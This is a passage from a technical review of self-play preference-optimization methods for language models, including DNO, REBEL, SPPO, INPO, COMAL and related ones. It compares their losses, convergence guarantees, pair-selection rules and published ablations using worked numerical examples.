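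Tsai and colleagues describe the margin filter as an approximation, not a requirement for reaching the Nash policy. They also note that the improvement guarantee only compares a model with its immediate predecessor, on the training prompts and under the training preference function, so it does not imply that benchmark scores will rise every round or that the student will overtake its teacher.

### REBEL: squared error on reward differences

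REBEL starts from any reward r(y) and follows the same steps to a squared error:

(λh(y, y') − (r(y) − r(y')))²

REBEL's loss uses the size of the reward gap, so a narrow win and a clear one have different targets. Gao and colleagues' iterative DPO baseline for summarisation uses the same reward model and also measures h from πₜ, but it keeps only the sign of the reward difference. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly clean test of the effect of using the gap's size.

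REBEL is also related to an older algorithm, the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's behaviour rather than in its parameters. Replacing REBEL's log-ratios with a linear approximation and solving the resulting least-squares problem gives exactly that algorithm. REBEL instead uses ordinary gradient descent, which avoids inverting a matrix with one row per parameter. The reward of the second response serves as a baseline for the first, which reduces noise.

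In every language experiment, Gao and colleagues took the reward r(y) from a reward model that scores one response at a time, so REBEL as tested does not play a game. With a fixed reward, the exact updates compound. After T rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(T r(y)/λ), which concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as T grows. For summarisation and for one of the two chat models, they subtracted 0.05 × log(πₜ(y)/π₀(y)) from r(y). With that term, the updates settle at a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/0.05), which is the ordinary RLHF solution with τ = 0.05. For the other chat model, based on Llama 3, they set the term to zero. These results are evidence about regression as a way to maximise a reward, but they provide little evidence about Nash policies.

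In the Llama 3 run, the loss also set targets that training was unlikely to reach. Gao and colleagues set η, which is 1/λ in their notation, to 10⁶ in the first round, 10⁴ in the second and 10² in the third. In the first round, a reward gap of 0.01 gives h a target of 10,000. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length, that is a change of about 10 in the log-probability of every token. One pass over the data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is unlikely to come close. As long as λh is tiny compared with the reward gap, the descent direction is the gradient of h multiplied by the gap. Training then favours the better response in proportion to the gap, and the size of each step is limited by the learning rate rather than the KL penalty.

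### REBEL's guarantee, with and without a scalar reward

Gao and colleagues do not assume that the policy can represent the exact update. They assume that in every round the regression has a mean squared error of at most ε on pairs like its training pairs, where y comes from πₜ and y' comes from some base distribution μ. Then at least one of the T policies earns an average reward within

O(√(1/T) + √(C ε))

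of any comparison policy π*. Here C is the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y), so μ has to cover only the policy that one hopes to match. This condition is called single-policy coverage, and Gao and colleagues present it as much weaker than what earlier analyses required.

DNO's theorem bounds how far one round's result is from that round's target, while REBEL's bounds the performance of the whole run, so the two are not fully comparable. If μ is the current policy, the limit R ensures that DNO's coefficient is finite, but REBEL's can be very large when good responses are rare under the model.

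The proof also needs many rounds. It starts from a uniform policy and sets η to √(ln|Y|/(A²T)), where |Y| is the number of possible responses, T is the number of rounds, and A bounds how far any fitted reward lies from the average. It also uses the condition η ≤ 1/A, so T must be at least ln|Y|, which is about 11,500 for responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The Llama 3 run had three rounds, and its first value of η would meet the condition only if every fitted reward were within 0.000001 of the average.

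An appendix extends REBEL to general preferences. The reward becomes a payoff l(y, y'') = 2P(y ≻ y'') − 1 against a third response y'' from πₜ, and the loss becomes

(λh(y, y') − (l(y, y'') − l(y', y'')))²

Averaged over y'', the target is twice the difference in win rates, so for the same λ, h is twice as large as in DNO. Gao and colleagues also describe a version that replaces each payoff with a judgement of 0 or 1. This removes the factor of two, because the judgement averages to P instead of 2P − 1. Comparing the two versions therefore requires adjusting λ.

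This extension has a convergence guarantee of the same form, but C is now the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) over all policies π. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, C equals one divided by the probability of the least likely response under μ, which is extremely large for a language model. Earlier work on games had shown that data covering only the solution is not enough, because showing that no opponent beats a policy requires information about every opponent. Gao and colleagues conjecture that the stronger condition is unavoidable.

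The guarantee also now applies to the average of all the trained policies rather than to one of them. When the reward is fixed, the average policy earns the average of the individual rewards, so at least one policy must do at least as well. In a game, each policy may lose badly to a different opponent while the average loses to none. Gao and colleagues did not test this version and list training REBEL with a preference model as an open question.

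### SPPO: one response at a time

DNO and REBEL pair responses so that log Z cancels. Wu and colleagues fit the equation for each response on its own, and so have to supply a value for log Z. They sample K responses per prompt and estimate the win rate of each as its average probability of beating the K samples, according to a preference model. More samples could yield an estimate of log Z too, but they replace it with the constant 1/(2λ). The SPPO loss is

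(log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − (rₜ(y) − 1/2)/λ)²

Training should raise the probability of a response that wins more than half its comparisons, lower it for one that wins fewer than half, and leave it unchanged for one that wins exactly half.

Wu and colleagues motivate the constant with a special case in which every comparison has a certain winner and either response is equally likely to win. Even outside that case, the average of rₜ over responses from πₜ is exactly 1/2, since a policy ties with itself. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so log Z is at least 1/(2λ), with equality only when every response wins half the time. Otherwise, SPPO's targets are a little too high. For small differences in win rate, the excess is about the variance of rₜ divided by 2λ².

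For the answers A, B and C with a uniform start and λ = 0.1, the targets are +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. Probabilities that met these targets would sum to 1.10, but the best fit that sums to one is 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, the same as the exact update to two decimals. With λ = 0.01, however, meeting the targets would require A and B each to become 28 times as probable, which is impossible because both start at one third. The best fit then has h(A, C) = 7.1, compared with 10 for the exact update.

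The error can also affect a response of middling quality. In round 3 of the earlier table, C wins almost exactly half its comparisons. SPPO's target would lower its probability by 2%, but the exact update lowers it by about a fifth, because A's probability rises and the total must stay at one. With a real language model, the conflict is less visible in the training loss. A few sampled responses hold a negligible share of the total probability, so the model can raise the probability of all of them by lowering that of responses nobody sampled.

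Wu and colleagues accept a constant log Z as an approximation because they consider it a worse problem that pairwise losses fix only the gap between two responses' log-probabilities. They cite evidence that DPO lowers the loser's probability but barely changes the winner's. Gao and colleagues object that the constant log Z is a heuristic and that pairing makes it unnecessary. With enough pairs to cover all the likely responses, the gaps and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine every probability, and the pairwise loss would be the better choice. With only a few responses per prompt, the pairwise loss leaves the overall level of their probabilities undetermined, while SPPO sets it approximately.

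SPPO's convergence theorem assumes that the policy can perfectly fit the loss with exact win rates and the true log Z, and that 1/λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Under these assumptions, the average policy approaches the Nash policy at a rate of 1/√T. Wu and colleagues trained with estimated win rates and a constant in place of log Z, so SPPO as they ran it, like practical DNO, has no convergence proof.

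At the beginning of each round, the losses hardly differ. The policy still equals πₜ, so h = 0, and ∇log π(y) averages to zero over fresh samples, so SPPO's constant has no effect on the average gradient. The average descent directions of SPPO and of REBEL with win-rate rewards are both proportional to the gradient of the win rate against πₜ, and full DNO's is nearly so because σ is almost linear. The losses differ substantially only as the policy moves away from πₜ. In short runs with matched step sizes, a large difference in results is therefore more likely to come from the data or the annotator than from the choice of loss.

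### One pair through every loss

Suppose that y wins 70% of its comparisons with responses from πₜ and y' wins 40%, that y beats y' with probability 0.8, and that every penalty is 0.1.

| Loss | What training fits | h at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | σ(0.1h) to σ(0.3) = 0.574 | 3 |
| REBEL with win-rate rewards | 0.1h to 0.7 − 0.4 | 3 |
| SPPO | log-ratios to +2 for y and −1 for y' | 3 |
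| IPO, soft label | h to (0.8 − 0.5)/0.1 | 3 |
| IPO, one hard label | h to 1/(2 × 0.1) | 5 |
| DPO, soft label | σ(0.1h) to 0.8 | 13.9 |
| Practical DNO | σ(0.1h) to 1 | no finite minimum |

The odds of y over y' grow by a factor of 20 at h = 3, 148 at h = 5, and about a million at h = 13.9. Repeated labels would bring IPO's average target back to 3, so its hard-label result is less extreme than it looks. Practical DNO has no such correction once the filter has fixed the winner. At h = 3, where full DNO stops, practical DNO's loss still gives the pair 85% of its initial weight.

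IPO and DPO measure h from the fixed reference policy, while DNO, REBEL and SPPO measure it from πₜ, which is the same model only in the first round. In later rounds, an h of 3 limits the total change under IPO, but under DNO, REBEL or SPPO it is added to the change from all earlier rounds.

Small changes in a formula also matter. The payoff in REBEL's appendix runs from −1 to 1, so that version gives h = 6. For cases where only one pair is available, Wu and colleagues give a form of SPPO that replaces the two average win rates with the direct probability of 0.8. Its targets are +3 and −3, so it also gives h = 6.

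The four values all equal 3 only because the numbers were chosen so that 0.7 − 0.4 equals 0.8 − 0.5. In round 1 of the three-answer example, A has a higher average win rate than C (0.53 against 0.43), but A beats C only 40% of the time. For this pair, full DNO, REBEL with win-rate rewards and SPPO all have a target of h = +1. The target is −1 for soft-label IPO and about −4 for soft-label DPO, so on this pair alone these two methods would train the model in the opposite direction.

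## Variants meant to make the final model converge

The convergence proofs for SPO and SPPO cover the average of the policies from all rounds. To deploy that average, a developer would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. Developers instead deploy one checkpoint, usually the last. Researchers therefore distinguish average-iterate convergence, which concerns the mixture of all checkpoints, from last-iterate convergence, which concerns the final model.

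### How the final policy moves away

In the three-answer game, one exact update from the uniform policy with λ = 0.1 gives the answers probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The KL divergence from the Nash policy (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) to the current policy rises from 0.087 to 0.184 with this update, then to 0.364 and 0.548 after the second and third updates. Averaging the uniform policy and the three updated ones gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. This average policy loses to its best opponent 54% of the time, while the last policy loses to its own best opponent 57% of the time.

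Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it. Each exact update changes the divergence by

KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π* ‖ πₜ) = log Z − P(π* ≻ πₜ)/λ

The Nash policy here uses all three answers, so it wins exactly half the time against any policy, and the last term is 1/(2λ). Since log Z is at least 1/(2λ), the divergence cannot fall, and it rises unless πₜ is already the Nash policy.

If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response and wins more than half the time against any other policy. With small enough steps, the divergence then falls and the final model of plain self-play converges. The variants below matter most when preferences contain cycles.

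### Two anchors: INPO, MPO and RSPO

A penalty for distance from the reference policy pulls the spiral inwards. Munos and colleagues used one in Nash-MD, whose last policy converges in the penalised game. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, proposed INPO, which keeps the penalty but plays against the current policy instead of a mixture:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−τ/λ) π_ref(y)^(τ/λ) exp(rₜ(y)/λ)

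The log-ratio difference now has two anchors:

hₜ(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − (τ/λ) log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − τ/λ) log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y'))

and the loss is (hₜ(winner, loser) − 1/(2λ))². As in online IPO, the hard labels average out to the right target when both responses are independent samples from πₜ. INPO therefore needs only one judgement per pair, whereas full DNO and SPPO need an estimate of each response's win rate.

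Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) derived nearly the same rule from a different starting point in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO). MPO maximises the win rate against πₜ minus the penalties τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) and λ KL(π ‖ πₜ). The solution is INPO's update with λ + τ in place of λ. The INPO paper proves that the last policy's error falls as 1/T, while the MPO paper cites a proof that it shrinks by a constant factor each round (linear convergence). The two proofs analyse the same update with different step sizes, so the faster rate does not show that MPO is the better algorithm.

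Convergence still depends on the step size. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the policy in the three-answer game converges to the penalised Nash policy. Dividing both by three keeps their ratio the same but makes the policy spiral away from that target.

RSPO (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a term wR(π, π_ref) to the SPPO loss, where R can be any of several distance measures. Setting the gradient to zero at π = πₜ shows that the corresponding penalty weight in the game is wλ/2, so the weight in the code has to be converted before it can be compared with τ in other papers.

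Tang and colleagues tried the usual KL penalty, which they call reverse KL, and forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses and so penalizes a model for giving them low probability. In their experiments, stronger forward KL shortened responses and reverse KL raised the raw win rate. Their last-iterate convergence result requires the regularizer R to be at least as strongly curved as the KL term for the previous policy. Reverse KL and a sum of the two meet this condition, but forward KL alone generally does not.

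All three methods converge to a penalised solution, which some opponent can beat more than half the time.

### Looking one step ahead: ONPO and EGPO

Cycling happens partly because each update responds to an opponent that is about to change. Optimistic methods predict the change. In ONPO, which many of the INPO researchers proposed in Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, the policy takes one step using the latest win rates and another that assumes the next win rates will be the same. The combined effect is

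log πₜ₊₁(y) = log πₜ(y) + (2rₜ(y) − rₜ₋₁(y))/λ + constant

If a response's win rate is falling, the update credits it with less than its latest win rate.

ONPO has no reference penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove a 1/T rate for the average policy and caution that the last policy may not converge, though their algorithm outputs the last policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues partly resolve this problem in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025). They study the same exact update, which they call optimistic multiplicative weights, and prove that after a burn-in period the last policy converges linearly to a Nash policy of the plain game.

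Their proof requires a Nash policy that gives every response some probability. The three-answer game has one, and their step-size condition there is λ > 0.6. With λ = 0.6, a linear approximation near the Nash policy shows the distance to it shrinking by about 1.4% per round, which halves it in 48 rounds. Plain self-play with the same λ moves away from the Nash policy at about the same speed. But for a language model, requiring every response to have some probability means that every possible string, including gibberish, wins half its comparisons with the Nash policy. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that the last policy of such methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two actions per player.

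ONPO's implementation uses one batch of pairs for both steps. After n batches, the exact policy includes the last batch's win rates twice and each earlier batch's once, so it has moved about as far as it would in n + 1 ordinary steps. With three batches and equal λ, ONPO therefore moves about a third farther than plain self-play, which could affect its score regardless of any gain from prediction.

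EGPO, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues, makes an INPO update to get a trial policy, measures win rates against it instead of extrapolating, then returns to πₜ and repeats the update with the new win rates. The last policy converges linearly in the penalised game. With a uniform reference policy and a small enough τ, it also comes within ε of a Nash policy of the plain game in a number of steps proportional to λ/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

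When the policy is a table of probabilities, one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss reproduces each half of the update exactly, so EGPO does not need to fully minimise a new loss every round. This equivalence assumes that the pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Nearly all such responses would be meaningless, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. They are also the only group here to include noisy win rates in the analysis of an optimistic or extragradient method. In their analysis, noise of variance σ² adds at most 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ to the final divergence, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. If each win rate came from a single yes-or-no judgement, this term would be about 22 in the three-answer game with τ = 0.1, even though the uniform starting policy is already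 within 0.05 of the solution.

### Moving the reference: COMAL and MPO's resets

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, remove the bias of the penalised game by solving a sequence of such games. They find the penalised Nash policy, make it the new reference policy, and repeat. Each solution satisfies

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)/τ)

This is the shared update with one change, which is that win rates are measured against the new policy instead of the old one. On the three-answer game with τ = 0.1, the solutions are:

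| Resets | Probability of A, B, C | KL from the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.19, 0.24 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.57, 0.15, 0.28 | 0.010 |

After the third reset, the best opponent wins only 51.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any τ, the divergence never increases and the last policy converges to a Nash policy of the plain game. Another theorem allows approximate solutions if each stage makes enough progress. The main theorem again assumes that some Nash policy can produce every response the initial model could.

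An experiment with three answers, each preferred to the next in a cycle with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%, confirmed this behaviour. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all cycled away from the Nash policy, INPO stopped at a fixed distance from it, and COMAL reached it.

With language models, COMAL approximately solves each penalised game with six iterations of INPO, each on a different sixth of the prompts, and then resets the reference. A full run has 18 iterations. The training pairs are the best and worst of five samples, so they are not the independent draws that INPO's loss assumes. INPO and iterative IPO degraded sharply at the seventh iteration on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not on Qwen2.5-7B. Both sets of runs used the same annotator, which suggests that the starting model caused the drop. Liu and colleagues suspect Llama's extensive earlier post-training.

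That annotator was also a poor test of whether a method prevents cycling. It averaged the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models with equal weight, so y beats y' more than half the time exactly when the sum of its two scores is higher, and no majority cycle can occur. (Unequal weights can create one, as an example in the paper's appendix shows.) One response normally beats all the others, and plain self-play with small steps would also converge. COMAL's advantage in these runs is evidence about a training schedule, but it cannot come from avoiding preference cycles. A looser penalty probably doesn't fully explain it either, because iterative IPO resets its reference every iteration and still did worse against the training annotator.

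Wang and colleagues use the same idea to take MPO to the plain game, and prove that it converges eventually, without a rate. Their implementation departs from the theorem in an important way. It replaces both the reference policy and the opponent at fixed intervals, and keeps both frozen in between. If training converges within an interval, the result is the best reply to the old policy,

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₜ)/τ)

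which is plain self-play with λ = τ and moves away from the Nash policy on the three-answer game. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply to MPO as run. In an ablation, Wang and colleagues found that resetting the reference beat keeping it fixed, and read this as confirmation of the theory. Resetting also lets the model move further from its starting point, which could produce the same result in a short run.

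### Changing the opponent or the target: MNPO and S-SPPO

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single opponent with a group, which can be earlier checkpoints. The update starts from the geometric mean of the group's policies and rewards a response for its average win rate against them. The method has the familiar 1/√T guarantee for the average policy, but a version with several different annotators has no guarantee. The practical loss draws both responses from the current policy, so its labels measure wins against that policy alone, and the older checkpoints enter only through the log-ratios.

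*S-SPPO* keeps SPPO's update but moves the target win probability towards one half when two responses have similar meanings, because reward models often assign near-duplicates win probabilities far from one half. A separate term pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses. The 1/√T guarantee for the average policy applies to the adjusted preferences, which can have a different Nash policy. If A and C had a similarity of 0.9, C's win rate against A would fall from 60% to 51%, and the Nash policy would change to probabilities of 0.59, 0.02 and 0.39 for A, B and C.

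### Applying the bounds to three rounds

The main guarantees, all for exact updates, are:

| Method | Policy covered | Game | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | average | plain | 1/√T |
| INPO | average | penalised | 1/√T |
| INPO | last | penalised | 1/T |
| MPO, fixed reference | last | penalised | linear |
| MPO, exact resets | last | plain | none given |
| RSPO | last | penalised by R | none given |
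| ONPO | average | plain | 1/T |
| ONPO's update, full-support Nash policy | last | plain | linear after burn-in |
| EGPO | last | penalised | linear |
| COMAL | last | plain | none given for resets |
| MNPO | average | multiplayer | 1/√T |
| S-SPPO | average | adjusted | 1/√T |

INPO's main experiments ran for three iterations, and Tang and colleagues also compared iterative methods at the third iteration. With so few iterations, whether a convergence rate is informative depends on its constants.

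For plain self-play, the average policy's duality gap after T rounds is at most 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy to any opponent. The duality gap is the best opponent's win rate minus the policy's own, so it never exceeds 1, and the bound is informative only when T is above 16D. That takes 18 rounds in the three-answer game. For a language model, it would take more than 160 rounds even if the guarantee covered only opponents within a KL divergence of 10.

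ONPO's published bound, 4√D/T, cannot be right for large D, although it looks much better. Suppose one response always beats another but starts with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem's step size raises its log-odds by about 0.25 per round, so after 200 rounds the response is still extremely rare and the gap is still almost 1, while the stated bound is 0.2. The standard argument gives about 4D/T, which keeps the 1/T rate but requires about 40 rounds for D = 10.

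After T rounds, INPO's last-iterate bound is at least 32/(τ²(T + 1)). The starting model is already within 1/(2τ) of the penalised Nash policy, because the penalty for any policy further away would exceed its possible gain in win rate. The bound improves on this only after about 64/τ rounds, or 640 for τ = 0.1.

Linear rates look more promising, but their proofs require small steps, and so a large λ. Liu and colleagues prove a linear rate for INPO's update when λ is at least τ + 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, λ must be at least 5.1, and three rounds are then guaranteed to remove only about 3% of the divergence. Their best INPO runs used a λ of 0.002 and a τ of about 0.0007, but the theorem would require a λ of about 750 for that τ. With λ = 0.002, a win-rate gap of 0.3 sets a log-ratio target of 150, so training almost certainly stopped far short of the exact update. EGPO's condition is stricter,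 since λ must exceed twice the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.1, three updates are guaranteed to remove 0.015% of the divergence.

Only COMAL's guarantee that the divergence never increases is informative after three resets. It does not establish how much the divergence falls, and it requires solving each penalised game exactly or nearly so.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) analyses gradient steps on a policy's parameters instead of exact updates to its probabilities. Global convergence cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions about the network. Under such assumptions, online IPO's last policy converges if the reference penalty is strong enough and, with sampled gradients, if the batches keep growing. Adding a second anchor to a recent policy removes the condition on the penalty. The practical version,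 Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the model's weights as that anchor, so it again differs from the analysed algorithm.

Three exact rounds can be enough when win rates hardly depend on the opponent. If P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + f(y) − f(y'), a response's win rate against any policy is f(y) plus a constant. The best reply in the penalised game is the same for every opponent, so a single step reaches the Nash policy. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) extends this to preferences that depart only slightly from the additive form, for which repeated best replies converge at a geometric rate. When the form holds exactly, ordinary RLHF with f as the reward has the same solution, so a game-based method offers no advantage in the final policy.

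## How the training pairs are made, and what the ablations show

Convergence proofs take the training pairs as given, but a developer has to decide how many responses to sample, which to compare, and how long to keep the pairs. Published runs differ at least as much in these choices as in their losses. The best evidence about the effects of these choices comes from ablations (runs that remove or change one component) of DNO, which has the most elaborate procedure.

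### From samples to pairs

Many of the chat experiments take their prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers from several models and ratings by GPT-4. Self-play methods keep the prompts and replace the answers with new samples.

| Method | Samples per prompt | When it samples | Pairs it trains on | Filter | Old pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 2, from the mixture policy | continuously | the 2 samples | none | not reused |
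| REBEL, default | 2, from the current policy | every batch | the 2 samples | none | not reused |
| REBEL, Llama 3 run | 5, from the current policy | each round, on all prompts | best and worst | none | not reused |
| SPPO | 5, from the current policy | each round, on a new third of the prompts | best and worst | none | not reused |
| INPO | 8, from the current policy | each round, on about 20,000 new prompts | best and worst | "best" must beat "worst" | not reused |
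| DNO | 5, from the current policy, plus a gold response | each round, on a new third of the prompts | all pairs that pass the filter | high rating for the winner, minimum margin | up to 30% of the last round's, 15% of the round before |

IPO-MD and online IPO need new pairs throughout training, because Calandriello and colleagues derive their results for pairs sampled from the model as it changes. DNO, SPPO and INPO depend less on new pairs, because their target is a win rate against πₜ, which stays fixed until the round ends. Their samples can still become less useful if the policy moves towards responses that the batch hardly covers.

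By default, REBEL uses two samples per prompt, and in their first chat experiment Gao and colleagues drew new ones for every batch of 32. For Llama 3, they sampled five responses per prompt for the whole dataset at once and paired the best with the worst. They explain that including the best response improves coverage of good policies, which REBEL's guarantee requires, and that pairing it with the worst widens the reward gap, which they found helpful in practice. However, the Llama 3 run also used a different starting model, reward model and set of prompts, so comparing it with the first experiment does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

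Suppose, for simplicity, that the annotator always prefers the better response and never contradicts itself. A response's win rate against the policy then equals its percentile among the policy's own responses. The average win-rate gap is 1/3 between two random samples, but selection widens it to 2/3 between the best and worst of five and 7/9 between the best and worst of eight. Selection also leaves few middling responses in the training data, since a median response has only a one-in-eight chance of being the best or worst of five.

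Wu and colleagues select SPPO's pairs this way, training on the two responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores. The other three responses serve only as opponents for estimating win rates. In an ablation, they kept the same pairs but estimated win rates from those two responses alone. If P is the probability that the winner beats the loser, the two estimated win rates then differ by P − 1/2, so SPPO's target for h becomes the soft-label IPO target, with πₜ as the reference policy.

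Using two responses instead of five for the estimate made almost no difference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. After three rounds, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which uses a regression to adjust the raw win rate for differences in response length, was 28.3% with two responses and 28.5% with five. The raw win rate was 28.2% with two and 31.0% with five, but the five-response model also wrote answers that were about 10% longer. SPPO's settings may explain the small effect. With λ at 0.001, training probably stopped far short of its targets, as in the REBEL and INPO runs, so the targets' signs mattered more than their exact sizes.

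INPO's main runs use a knockout tournament to pick the best and worst of eight responses. After four first-round matches, the four winners play on to find the best response, and the four losers play on to find the worst. These two responses are then compared, and the pair enters training only if the supposed best response wins. This takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. If preferences contain a cycle, however, the result depends on how the responses are matched up. With three responses in a strict cycle, the one that sits out the first match always wins.

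Selection also changes what INPO's loss fits, because the two responses are no longer independent samples. Suppose a policy produces good, middling and bad responses equally often, the better response always wins, and λ is 0.1. With independent pairs, the first round's loss is smallest when h between a good and a bad response is 6.7, as the exact update requires. With the best and worst of eight, 92% of the pairs match a good response against a bad one, each with a target of 5, and the loss is smallest when h is 5.1. The policy still moves in the right direction, but the update is no longer the one used in INPO's convergence proof.

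### DNO's pair rule

For each prompt, Rosset and colleagues send GPT-4 Turbo five samples from the model and one gold response, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. GPT-4 Turbo rates all six on a six-point scale in a single query. A winner needs a rating of at least 5, and the loser must be at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner is the model's own sample. Every pair that meets these conditions enters training. A simple detector marks highly repetitive samples as losers.

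In each round after the first, Rosset and colleagues add some pairs from earlier rounds, which they call look-back. This is meant to stop the new model from returning to behaviour that earlier rounds penalised. They do not sample new responses to the old prompts, so with each round these pairs become less representative of the current model's output.

DNO's samples are not quite draws from πₜ, even when they are new. Rosset and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If the model gives one next token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the lower temperature changes these to 96% and 4%, and top-p sampling then removes the second token. SPPO samples at temperature 1 without top-p sampling, so its responses are draws from πₜ.

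The ablations involve two alternatives to DNO's pair rule. Rosset and colleagues' re-implementation of SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) skips the ratings and treats the gold response as better than every sample. The original SPIN used the answers in a supervised dataset as the winners. DNO-Restrictive keeps the ratings but accepts only pairs in which the gold response wins.

Suppose the five samples for one prompt have ratings of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the gold response has a rating of 5. The rules produce these pairs:

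| Rule | Gold beats sample | Sample beats gold | Sample beats sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| SPIN rule | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Best and worst sample | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of SPIN's five pairs contradicts the ratings, because it places the gold response above the sample rated 6. Another places the gold response above a sample with the same rating. The number of pairs per prompt varies a great deal in DNO, whereas SPPO always uses one. DNO makes no pairs from a prompt if no response reaches 5, so it gives more weight to prompts that draw both good and bad responses from the model.

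### The matched runs in the DNO paper

Rosset and colleagues compared these rules from the same starting model, a 7-billion-parameter model called Orca-2.5, with the same UltraFeedback prompts. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results were:

| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 | 7.0 | 1,174 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 11.6 | 8.0 | 1,420 |
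| SPIN rule | 16.2 | 16.1 | 1,922 |
| DNO-Lookahead | 18.6 | 18.3 | 1,907 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5 | 18.2 | 1,884 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.6 | 19.2 | 1,795 |
| DNO | 22.6 | 25.0 | 2,228 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that a model must learn from comparisons in which it beats its teacher. DNO's lead over DNO-Restrictive, which seems to support this, is 5.8 points on raw win rate but 1.0 point with length control. DNO's answers were 24% longer, so much of its raw advantage may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

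The two runs also differed in the amount of training. Over three rounds, DNO produced about 214,000 new pairs and DNO-Restrictive about 70,000. Since each round passes over its pairs at most once, DNO made roughly three times as many updates. A fair test of the effect of pairs in which the model's response wins would use the same number of updates in both runs.

The comparison between SPIN and DNO-Restrictive is more informative. Both train only on pairs that the gold response wins, but DNO-Restrictive uses ratings to remove the doubtful ones. It scored 5.4 LC points higher, with fewer pairs and slightly shorter answers. By the third round, the model's response beat the gold response in 32,400 of DNO's new pairs and lost in 7,100. These counts exaggerate the model's progress, because DNO compared five samples with each gold response and required a smaller margin for the model to win. Still,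 without ratings, a rule that always picks the gold response would mislabel many of those comparisons.

Further supervised training alone nearly matched SPIN's LC win rate. All these runs began after one epoch of Orca-2.5's supervised training. Two more epochs raised the LC win rate from 10.8% to 15.9%, compared with 16.2% for SPIN, but raised the raw win rate only from 7.0% to 8.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored without a judge, accuracy fell from 64% to 54% under DNO and to 45% under SPIN, so the choice of pairs can also affect abilities outside chat.

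DNO-Lookahead tests whether the order of training matters. Rosset and colleagues collected the pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them for one epoch. The resulting model's LC win rate was 4.0 points lower than DNO's, and its raw win rate was 6.7 points lower. Since the pairs were the same, their quality cannot explain the difference. But the shuffled run changed two things at once. Later pairs no longer matched the model being trained, and the reference policy stayed fixed instead of resetting each round. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, DNO-Lookahead did better than DNO, 7.70 to 7.48.

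The direct evidence for the margin filter is weaker. Rosset and colleagues ran offline DPO for one epoch on all 63,000 original UltraFeedback pairs, and separately on the 42,000 whose ratings differed by at least one point out of ten. The filtered data gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for the full set. With 805 prompts, the sampling error of each score is about one point, so this single comparison can't establish whether filtering helps, though it suggests that dropping a third of the pairs did little harm.

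A larger run used about 600,000 prompts from several datasets over six rounds and reached an LC win rate of 33.1%. Its advantage appeared only in the later rounds. After three rounds of about 100,000 prompts each, its LC win rate was 21.8%, slightly below the 22.6% of the original run with 20,000 prompts per round, so the number of prompts alone does not explain the final result. Rosset and colleagues suspect that more rounds matter more than more data per round, but they did not test this with the total number of prompts held fixed, and the larger run also used a different mix of prompts. Its final MT-Bench score was 6.97, lower than the smaller run's 7.48.

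### An independent re-implementation

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of practical DNO. They had run the experiments in 2024 on two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o rated the responses and supplied the gold ones, and each model trained for three rounds on separate thirds of UltraFeedback. (Runs with open-weight annotators also improved on the starting models.)

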